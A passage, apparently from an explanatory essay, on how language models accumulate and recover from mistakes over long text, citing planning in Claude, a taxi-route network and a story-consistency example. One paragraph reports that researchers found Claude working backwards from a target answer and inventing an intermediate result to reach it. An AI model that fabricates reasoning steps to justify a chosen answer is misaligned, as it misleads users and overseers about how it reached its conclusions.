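| 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 98% |

If there is even a modest chance of recovering from a mistake, the length of the text soon stops mattering. A recovered text may still contain the original mistake, so the calculation doesn't apply to a formal proof, which a checker will reject for one invalid step. But in an explanation or a story, noticing and correcting the mistake is often enough.

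Planning might help a model recover after sampling an unlucky word. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available before it began its line, so a word that didn't fit one ending could still have led to the other. Planning can also make matters worse. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude worked backwards from a target answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. A mistaken target would then produce further mistakes, each consistent with the last.

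How well a model recovers depends on its training. The taxi network trained on random wandering coped with detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes. To recover from a mistake in a story, a model also needs information about the facts of the story. If it writes that Ann unlocked the door although Bob has the key, it can explain in the next sentence that Bob had lent her the key, but only if its activations still encode that Bob had it.
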